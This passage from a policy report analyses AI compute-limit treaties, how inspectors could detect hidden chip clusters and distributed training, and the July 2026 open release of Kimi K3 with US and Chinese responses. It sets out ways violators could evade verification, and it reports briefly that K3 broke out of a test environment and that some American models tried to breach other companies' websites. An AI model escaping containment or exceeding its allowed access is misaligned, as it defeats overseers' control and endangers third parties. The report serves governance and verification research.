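Finke proposes a much shorter agreement, lasting five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If governments couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Once the conditions were met, governments would raise the compute limit in steps, which would reduce the sudden jump in capability that Belrose feared at the end of a pause. But Finke acknowledges that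 with a fixed end date, companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the five years preparing for a rush.

He also considers ending the limits after a period without serious AI incidents. This would be easy to check, but he points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. Harmful incidents might also continue throughout the halt, however safe the newer models were, because people can already strip the safeguards from open models.

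The plans also differ on withdrawal. MIRI's treaty would require 12 months' notice, and the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. Even then, other members could act against it if it pursued ASI. These terms are so harsh that a government determined to leave might stop complying, as North Korea did with the NPT.

Finke wants countries to be able to leave the agreement with four months' notice. He imagines an outsider that obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have just enough time to leave and stay ahead. But this assumes that the outsider has to train its own model. If strong weights were already public, it could start with post-training on the chips it had, and members might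 have much less than four months to react.

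## Finding violations that need only a few chips

MIRI's draft treaty would require every member country to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A government could cheat by leaving a cluster off its list, and the other members would then have to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded in a July 2026 study that inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s but would struggle to find one with a few hundred. A few hundred chips are too few to pre-train a frontier model in any reasonable time, but enough to post-train one whose weights have been published.

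### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever somebody has enough chips to break an agreement, inspectors must control those chips. This gives inspectors three tasks:

- **Keep monitored chips from misuse.** Inspectors would watch declared sites with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If doubts remained, they could cut the power to the whole site.
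- **Track new chips.** They would follow each chip from the factory to an approved site. So few companies make advanced chips that governments could stop production altogether if tracking failed.
- **Find hidden chips.** They would have to locate the chips that owners already had when the agreement began and did not declare.

The amount of compute needed for a violation hardly affects the first two tasks. Inspectors monitor chips individually, so their methods work as well when a violation takes 100 chips as when it takes 100,000, although they would have more sites to cover in the first case. Secret chip factories would become more practical if a violation needed only a few simple chips, but a factory would still be larger and easier to spot than the cluster it supplied.

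Hidden chips are harder to find when a violation needs fewer of them, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more ordinary buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this task to fail first. They compared eight existing proposals and found that these focus more on chips already under inspectors' control than on hidden ones.

### What a hidden site looks like from outside

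Analysts who search satellite images for data centres look mainly for cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings of that size have such equipment, so it stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

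The table shows what each size of cluster could do if its chips ran at half their theoretical speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. The two limits are the ban on new training in MIRI's draft and the much higher limit in *A Narrow Path*.

| H100s | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | 3 years |
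| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 300 years |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | Nothing unusual | 2 years | 2,000 years |

A ban at 10^27 FLOP is much easier to verify than MIRI's limit, since a site too small for satellites to pick out would need more than three years to break the ban, and one with 1,000 chips would need decades. Stricter limits prevent more AI development but are harder to enforce. For example, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could break MIRI's limit in under two weeks.

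The evidence on satellites is thin and comes mostly from one program, which Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Two of those drew 0.5 MW, about what the 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1 would draw. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better than open research, so the smallest site anyone can detect may well be below 10,000 H100s.

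Electricity records are of limited help in finding small data centres. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, which is few enough for inspectors to visit. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. An owner can also generate power on site.

Sales records are more useful. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though it located the sites of only 15%. It searched only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could find many more. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving roughly a million, or about 5% of the total, unaccounted for. That is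 still far more than anyone would need for the violations in the table.

These estimates assume that no owner is trying to hide a site. If one is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 chips could exceed even the 10^27 limit in about four months.

If inspectors track all new chips, they need to search only for those already in private hands when the agreement starts, and hidden chips wear out over time. This helps inspectors only if the chips don't become more useful in the meantime, but they do whenever someone finds a more efficient way to train AI models.

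### Verification for large projects

*How to Catch a GPU* is about whether inspectors can find chips. The most detailed account of how to check what people do with them comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They propose six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside the chips, which would keep a record of their work
2. Network taps that intercept data passing between chips
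3. Sensors that measure power use and similar quantities, to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
5. Interviews with staff
6. Intelligence work by each country

The layers are largely independent, and Baker and colleagues think each could eventually verify compliance by itself. Someone who fooled the network taps would still have to fool the power sensors and keep the staff quiet. But nobody has built or properly tested much of the equipment, and until somebody does, a determined government could probably get around the first three layers. The other three need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work.

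Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, partly so that inspectors would leave smaller users alone. This includes any frontier pre-training run but excludes DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1, which used 512 chips for less than 12 days. Their system could confirm that nobody was training a new frontier model in a declared data centre, but it was not designed to stop people improving downloaded models.

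### What 16 chips can do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a week and two years as the times an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need to reach 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Simple arithmetic confirms both:

16 chips × 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP a day, the cluster would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks, so an owner could break all of the draft's training limits with a cluster that nobody has to declare. This speed assumes 8-bit numbers, and the times double if the developer trains with 16-bit numbers.

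Most fine-tuning is far below these limits. DeepSeek used roughly 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on R1's answers, an amount that 16 H100s could do in two days. Reinforcement learning takes much longer than its FLOP count suggests, because the model spends most of its time writing answers, and that work is limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic speed. Based on the chip hours DeepSeek reported, 16 chips would need more than a year to repeat all the work that turned V3 into R1.

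The number of chips also limits which models an owner can run, because a model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is a good test because it is among the largest open-weight models. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights at four bits each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes (TB). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes (GB), so the weights need at least 18 chips. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) puts the published files at 1.56 TB, which would need 20 chips. A working system also needs memory for the text it is processing.

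Sixteen H100s are therefore not quite enough to hold Kimi K3 at its published precision. Newer chips can have much more memory each, and NVIDIA (2026) tested the model on eight of its GB300s. MIRI's original limit counted only computing power, but a revision in April 2026 added a cap of 1,280 GB of chip memory, the total for 16 H100s. The cap is meant to hinder training spread over many sites, but it also means that any cluster able to hold Kimi K3 at that precision needs monitoring, whatever chips it uses.

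The margin is small enough that slightly heavier compression of the weights would remove it. Most open models are well below the cap. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, needs only nine H100s at one byte per weight. The 16-chip limit keeps only the very largest open models out of unmonitored clusters, and better compression will let those fit too.

Post-training needs more memory than running a model does. If a developer stores each weight of Kimi K3 in 16 bits, as is common in training, the weights alone fill 70 H100s, and training normally needs several times as much additional memory for the values used to update them. Methods that train only a small set of adjustments, such as LoRA, need less. Retraining all of Kimi K3 would probably take a few hundred chips, which is well above the treaty's limit but well below the size of any cluster that satellites have been shown to detect.

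A few hundred chips could also run thousands of copies of the model. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, which takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If 20 H100s reached 5% of their theoretical speed, which is a guess, they would produce about 10,000 tokens a second, enough for about 300 copies at 30 tokens a second each. Three thousand copies would need about 200 chips, or more if they worked with long documents. Inspectors trying to stop people from automating AI research with thousands of copies would therefore have to find a cluster that fits in two or three containers. This estimate doesn't show whether today's open models are good enough to make hiding such a cluster worthwhile.

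*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the same comparison for frontier models in general. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train one but only a few to run it. Like the MIRI draft, the paper gives this as a reason to prevent the training of dangerous models rather than try to contain them afterwards.

### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

MIRI's proposed limits on research rely on an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. In 2025, MIRI researchers estimated that the compute needed to match a capability somebody else has already reached falls by a factor of between 16 and 60 each year. Much of the difference is probably because later developers can copy published methods and learn from stronger models' outputs.

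The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today and shows what it would take in later years at each rate.

| Years from now | Threefold a year | 16-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 7.7 × 10^18 |
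| Total reduction after 4 years | 81-fold | 65,536-fold | 13 million-fold |
| Time on 16 H100s in year 4 | 2.4 years | 26 hours | 8 minutes |

At the slowest rate, the capability is still just above the threshold for MIRI's ban after four years. At the 16-fold rate, developers could reach it legally after about 20 months, and at the 60-fold rate after little more than a year. The eight minutes in the last column are hardly believable, which is a good reason not to extend the fastest rate that far.

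Which rate applies depends on the treaty's aim. If the aim is to stop anyone from going beyond the frontier, the threefold rate is probably the better guide, because there would be no stronger model to copy from. If the aim is to keep today's best closed capabilities from everyone else, the catch-up rates apply, and a compute limit would work for a year or two at most. A ban on research should slow all these rates, though nobody knows by how much. Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

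Governments could lower the limit as methods improve. MIRI's researchers calculate that at the threefold rate, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch would also shrink by two-thirds each year. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and a fifth of one after four, which is within the range of a gaming computer. Each reduction would push the limit further below what inspectors can detect.

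Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method. He says the same of releasing dangerous models. Losing track of chips is only difficult to reverse, because a government could still search for them.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers can also split a training run across several sites so that no single site is large. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this. In distributed training, the sites work together on one model and may all belong to one company. In decentralised training, many independent owners pool their chips, usually to build an open model that no single company controls.

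Large organisations already split training across sites. Google trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models across several data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how three American nuclear weapons laboratories continued pre-training Meta's open Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion weights, on recent scientific papers. Each laboratory trained on its own share of the data, and they exchanged only the weights. They later used the system on proprietary data. The laboratories were not hiding the work, but the project shows that organisations can improve an open model together without putting their chips or data in one place.

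Decentralised training over the ordinary internet is much harder. In normal training, the chips exchange updates to all the weights after every step. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results, and the sites compress the updates they send. This somewhat reduces the model's quality. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute for the same result.

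The largest decentralised pre-training runs that Epoch AI found used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models of the time. The compute used in such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. At that rate, it would provide about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation.

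Training a frontier model on phones and home computers would be even harder. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that it would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many for anyone to assemble in secret.

These comparisons with the frontier are reassuring for a treaty with a limit of 10^27 FLOP but less reassuring for MIRI's draft. All of the runs Epoch AI describes would have needed approval under the draft, and the largest came within a factor of two of the compute level it bans outright. Inspectors would have had little trouble finding the organisers of these runs because the networks were openly advertised, whereas a secret project would have to recruit its participants quietly.

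Decentralised methods also suit post-training better than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation goes into generating answers, and a site can generate them with a copy of the model that is a few training steps out of date. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to post-train QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba that the participants got for free.

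MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports a simulation in which many sites, each too small to attract monitoring, could together exceed every existing or proposed threshold for training compute, at a cost a determined government could afford. MIRI responded with the memory cap. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the researcher behind the simulation says the cap nearly doubles the cost of the operation and requires five times as many sites. He thinks the operation would almost certainly be discovered, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and any technician could report it. Inspectors who found one site might also find traces leading to others.

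This argument is convincing for secret frontier training, but it doesn't apply to post-training an open model, which might take only a few dozen sites and a handful of trusted people.

### What inspectors could check about fine-tuning

If people fine-tune on rented chips, cloud companies already have most of the information inspectors would want. To bill customers, they record which chips each one uses, for how long and with what network connections. Ansari rates these records as usable today. He describes a proposal for companies to add up each customer's chip hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

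Fine-tuning is usually too small to trigger such a warning. The 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the Qwen model is about 700 H100 hours at half speed, and thousands of ordinary businesses rent that much. A lower warning level would flag those businesses as well. Each provider's records also cover only its own customers, so a customer can divide the work among several providers. The records don't cover chips that people own themselves.

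With customer checks like those banks make, a cloud company would learn who is renting its chips and for what stated purpose. In 2023 the United States ordered its cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The checks might keep out a known criminal or a company under sanctions, but they would probably do little against someone with a clean record and a plausible business.

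Software classifiers can also tell training apart from other work. In cooperative tests, they identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power and memory use. Ansari warns that no one has systematically tested them against people who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when the work is divided among several providers. MIRI describes a new classifier and a method for spotting disguised training. Even a perfect classifier would show only that somebody was training a model, not whether they were teaching it to answer customers' questions or to write malware.

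Chip-level mechanisms could go further. An H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and power use, but Nvidia built those counters to find faults, and an owner can tamper with them. Ansari discusses two designs that would be harder to tamper with. One would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area, and each block would stop working when the owner's licensed allowance ran out. The other would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to check everything that enters or leaves the chip. Neither design exists yet, and they would not affect the millions of chips already sold, which are the ones people could hide.

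Inspectors could also check what a declared site is running. One of the MIRI papers shows that they can reproduce a model's outputs exactly if they know the operator's hardware and software setup. A site that declared the original weights of an open model could then not secretly run an improved version, because the outputs would differ. This would be useful for the large services that most people use, but inspectors would first need to know about the site.

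MIRI's researchers want to interview the people who could advance the AI frontier, whom they estimate at thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Interviews might reveal work on banned methods, but they would be a poor way to find fine-tuning, because far more people know how to do it. The team that made Alpaca, a fine-tuned model, in 2023 included five students.

Whistleblower protection needs no new technology, and MIRI calls it the easiest measure to introduce. Baker and colleagues add that its success depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of n people reports it is then 0.99^n. For 500 people, this is less than 1%, so a secret frontier laboratory would almost certainly be reported. For five people, it is 95%. The real chance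 of a report is unknown and surely varies, but the conclusion would be similar for any low figure.

Whistleblowers, satellites and sales records therefore work best against large projects, as do the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe. Against a small team with a downloaded model, a treaty would have to rely on the model being too weak to become dangerous with a few hundred chips' worth of extra training. Developers and governments can judge whether a model is that weak before its weights are public, although DeepSeek's and Cursor's results suggest that they could easily underestimate how far others will improve it.

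## Kimi K3 and unilateral open release

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 17 July 2026, promised to release the weights by 27 July, and released them that day. Governments had ten days' notice in which to examine the model or prevent the release, and none prevented it.

### From launch to download

Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported the launch on the evening of 16 July in New York, the morning of 17 July in Beijing. The headline's comparison with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a little generous. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, summarises Moonshot's own benchmark results, which put K3 generally ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but behind Fable 5 and, on some tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

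Within three days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped taking new subscribers. A Hugging Face page counted down to the release of the weights, and with less than two days left, 230 people were waiting for it. That small number is a poor measure of how widely the model could be used, because a few hosting companies can serve it to everyone else.

On 27 July Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), so other developers got some of the company's methods as well as its model. The licence lets people modify, fine-tune and run K3 on their own machines. Moonshot's licence for the earlier K2 required little beyond credit. Willison notes that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue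 had to display the name "Kimi K2".

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested K3, and the model broke out of the test environment. Ding and Anderson add in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, unlike American models in some incidents that summer, K3 did not try to breach other companies' websites. An escape is worrying in any model, but it is harder to deal with in an open one because Moonshot can change K3's successors but not the copies already released.

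Moonshot had good commercial reasons to publish. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that the company can keep selling subscriptions and access to K3 while other firms also host it. Those firms can then serve users whom Moonshot lacks the chips to serve. American export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' supply of advanced chips since 2022, and Chan thinks this scarcity makes open release more attractive to them, though it isn't the whole explanation. If he is right, controls that slow Chinese training also encourage Chinese developers to release their models openly.

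### One developer is enough

If ten developers can each train a model like K3 and only one releases the weights, the public still gets such a model. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Jack Hirshleifer illustrated it in 1983 with a low-lying island where each citizen maintains the sea wall along his own land. The lowest stretch of wall determines how much water gets in, so nobody gains by building higher than that. Likewise, the least restrained developer determines how much restraint the group achieves.

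Hirshleifer's islanders have no reason to build low dikes if they expect their neighbours to build high ones, but a developer has a reason to publish its weights even if it expects its rivals to keep theirs private. It would attract the customers who want to run a strong model privately. Promises alone are therefore unlikely to hold, so an agreement on release needs some way to deter publishing.

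Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The members of a group all want to do good and judge for themselves whether some action would be beneficial, but any one of them can take it for everybody. If n developers each have an independent chance p of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

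| Developers able to publish | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 58% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 76% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 94% |

Careful judgement doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a release would do one unit of net harm, and each developer estimates its value with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of one unit. A developer that publishes whenever its estimate is positive will wrongly publish 16% of the time. With ten developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 82%. The most optimistic developer in effect decides for all of them, and its estimate is the most likely to be too high.

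Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that members of such a group pool their information or defer to the group's judgement. Someone who can do neither should treat the others' reluctance as evidence against acting. A laboratory that is alone in wanting to publish has probably overestimated the benefits.

### Where the theory fits badly

The unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone has the same goal and differs only in judgement, but Moonshot also expected to make money from the release. A company in that position has little reason to defer to competitors who think it should keep its weights private, particularly when they would profit if it did.

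The developers' choices are not independent either. Once one company has published a model as good as K3, a second company adds little danger by publishing an equivalent, and may be more willing to do it. A single order from Beijing could also change the decisions of Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent together. The chance of a release then depends much more on one government's policy than on the number of companies.

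That number is also small, because few organisations have the chips, money and staff to train a model of this size. But even with few developers, a release becomes likely over time. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a model in each generation, the chance of at least one release is 27% in a single generation and 72% over four. Anyone who improves a published model can also publish the improved version, so far more people could improve K3 and release the result than could have trained K3 itself.

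Another difference is that open-weight models trail the frontier, by about four months in 2026 according to Epoch AI's estimate. An open release therefore usually gives people capabilities they could already buy, with safeguards, from a closed developer. But it also lets them remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved, which matters a good deal for hacking and biological weapons but less for most other uses.

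The lag would determine how long a pause by only the leading companies remained effective. If they had stopped in July 2026 and everyone else had continued at the same speed, open models would have reached the halted frontier around November. Closing the last part of the gap would probably take longer, because open developers could learn less from a frontier that had stopped moving. But four months is a short time to bring the remaining developers into an agreement.

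The theory also doesn't establish whether publishing is harmful. If K3 does more good than harm, having ten developers able to publish is an advantage, because one will probably go ahead even if the others are too timid. A rule that let any one of ten governments veto a release would instead err toward blocking useful models. If each government had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, a useful model would be blocked 65% of the time.

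### The American argument over a ban

By late July, some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to press reports that Anthropic mentioned in its statement on the subject. Such a ban could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3, and it would not have removed the files from anyone's computer.

Companies reacted quickly. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed later. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent safety-based limits on open models, and thinks the worry about such limits is reasonable because US officials had restricted Claude Fable 5 earlier that summer.

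The signatories argued that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, because intruders can break into it and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. They said that if advanced capabilities are concentrated in a few closed models, the failure of any one of them would affect everyone. They also argued that a large community can find weaknesses in open models and develop safeguards. Finally, they defended distillation as a normal and widely used technique.

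Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position on 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing against terrorists and criminals, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States and use AI for military superiority or repression, which it could do whether or not the weights are published.

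Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation of American models, and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would check for cyber and biological dangers and for alignment problems. He added that they would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese Communist Party's cooperation. This is the weakest-link argument again, since a model that fails an American test but is released in China is as dangerous as one that nobody tested.

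Everyone in the dispute had money at stake.

| Company | What it did in July 2026 | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Published K3 | Other firms' computers spread its model, while it still sells access |
| Nvidia | Signed the letter | More buyers for chips, since anyone running an open model needs them |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed the letter | Customers who rent their computers to run open models |
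| OpenAI | Signed the letter later | Freedom to publish its smaller models, while it sells access to the best |
| Anthropic | Opposed a ban and asked for tests | Fewer strong free rivals, if some open models failed the tests |

These interests do not show who was right. Anthropic had the most to gain from the ban it rejected, which counts in favour of its sincerity on that point, and the tests it wants would also apply to its own models. But the tests would still restrict open developers more. If a model fails, a closed developer can limit it to trusted customers or add monitoring, while an open developer can only withhold the weights or retrain. OpenAI's position was divided. Shortly before the company signed, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

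The companies all rejected a ban and disagreed mainly about whether open release helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories are right that outside researchers can study open models more thoroughly, but the fixes they develop do not reach the copies that attackers keep. Amodei doubts that openness favours defence. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years to develop and deliver even in the best case. He wants tests to decide such questions case by case, and acknowledges that some methods for making open models safer look promising. His position is more careful, though testers would also have to account for capabilities that others could add by post-training.

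Amodei is probably too quick to dismiss the effect of a ban on use. K3 is so large that most customers will reach it through a hosting company, and Chan expected big American platforms such as Databricks to offer it. If a ban stopped them, Moonshot would lose part of its reward for publishing the weights. But a ban would have serious drawbacks as a way to discourage the next release, because the weights would still be available to anyone with enough chips and American businesses would lose a cheap and capable model.

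### China's support for open release, and its draft controls

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and for the prevention of a "new historical injustice in AI". Open models let the Chinese government present itself as the partner of countries that cannot afford American ones. Yet on 22 July, five days before Moonshot published the weights, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the Ministry of Commerce was already consulting companies about tighter export controls on models, data and chip designs.

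China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued the draft on 16 October as Announcement No. 48. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue of those that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. The controls do not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so K3's weights were already exempt when the ministries published the draft.

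The thresholds are in an attachment, and published accounts of them differ. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a restriction on models trained on "important data", a legal category of information whose leak might endanger national security or public safety. They would also need at least 2 trillion weights, like K3, or a place among the world's top ten. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, treats these as separate rules. On its reading, training on important data can bring a model under the controls by itself, with some exceptions. So can any one of three measures of capability:

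- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 2 trillion weights
- a world-leading level of performance, as the draft defines it

If the newspaper's version were correct, a developer could escape the restriction by leaving important data out of the training set. The lawyers' account is more detailed and probably more reliable. On either reading, K3 would have been large enough to qualify, while the much smaller DeepSeek-V3 would have qualified only through its performance.

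A rule based on world-leading performance is also a poor way to limit danger. As the frontier advances, a model with K3's abilities will drop out of the top ten and its developer will be able to export it freely, even though it will still be as useful to hackers. The rule makes more sense as a way to protect a country's commercial lead.

The ministry explained to reporters how officials would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reproduces its answers in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

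| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not controlled |
| Installs a lightweight version on customers' devices | Not controlled |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export; an automatic licence is possible |
| Installs the model on other servers abroad | Export; needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights | Export; an automatic licence, nearly always immediate |

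Publishing the weights gives away far more than anything else in the table, yet it would be among the easiest to get approved. The spokesperson said that the government wanted to support an open-source ecosystem. As drafted, the controls would therefore not stop releases. They would give officials notice of a release and a legal basis for refusing the next one if they withdrew the automatic licence. Thorbecke makes this point in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, writing that Beijing "is making clear that it can". The American export rule of January 2025 required no licence for published weights.

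One part of the draft may have a stronger effect. It would prohibit the export of certain AI technology for generating malicious code and require a licence to export some technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. A strong general model can do some of both, and the published accounts don't make clear how officials would treat the release of such a model's weights. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Akin, the scope of the technologies is unsettled and officials have not released all the details of the simplified procedures.

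### Early effects

Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. They must state the recipient, the destination country and the technology's value. These requirements suit a sale much better than a publication, which has no particular recipient. Even so, registration has not prevented releases. *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a claim by a state broadcaster's social-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within days and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The broadcaster had an obvious interest in showing that the system was painless.

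Companies still changed what they released. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, before the draft appeared, Z.AI had instead carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

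In this case, the least restrained developers became somewhat more restrained without a treaty. The draft was probably not the only cause. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and customers who cannot download its best model will most likely use it on Alibaba's servers. How well the reductions hold up depends on whether the companies filtered the training data or only taught the models to refuse. Z.AI's approach does not depend on the model staying weak, because organisations that patch their software are safer from every attacker.

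The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state media commentary, defended the controls as routine and lawful and repeated that open-source releases would get approval on filing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted by the law firm on 3 December, still described the amendment as a proposal.

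### Who could stop the next release

The US government could not have stopped K3 by giving orders to American companies. Its main influence was through chips, and four years of export controls had not prevented Moonshot from training the model. Tighter controls might delay a successor, but they might also make Chinese companies more eager to publish its weights, for the reason Chan gives.

China's government could almost certainly have stopped K3's release. Moonshot is in Beijing, it announced the date in advance, and a Chinese company has little room to defy a direct order. If officials refused licences from now on, the supply of strong open models would shrink sharply, because Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI publish many of the best. But some would continue to come from American companies. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of their less capable models, and the start-up Thinking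 Machines released its first, Inkling, two days before K3's launch. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke to Krywko, thinks the next important open models may come from the large American companies.

The United States and China together have authority over most of the world's AI computing power, so they could prevent most open releases of models in this class for as long as training them takes a very large cluster. A few companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, also publish weights, but they have far less compute and often depend on American chips, so the two governments would have some influence over them. The US government might have to win a free-speech case before it could block releases.

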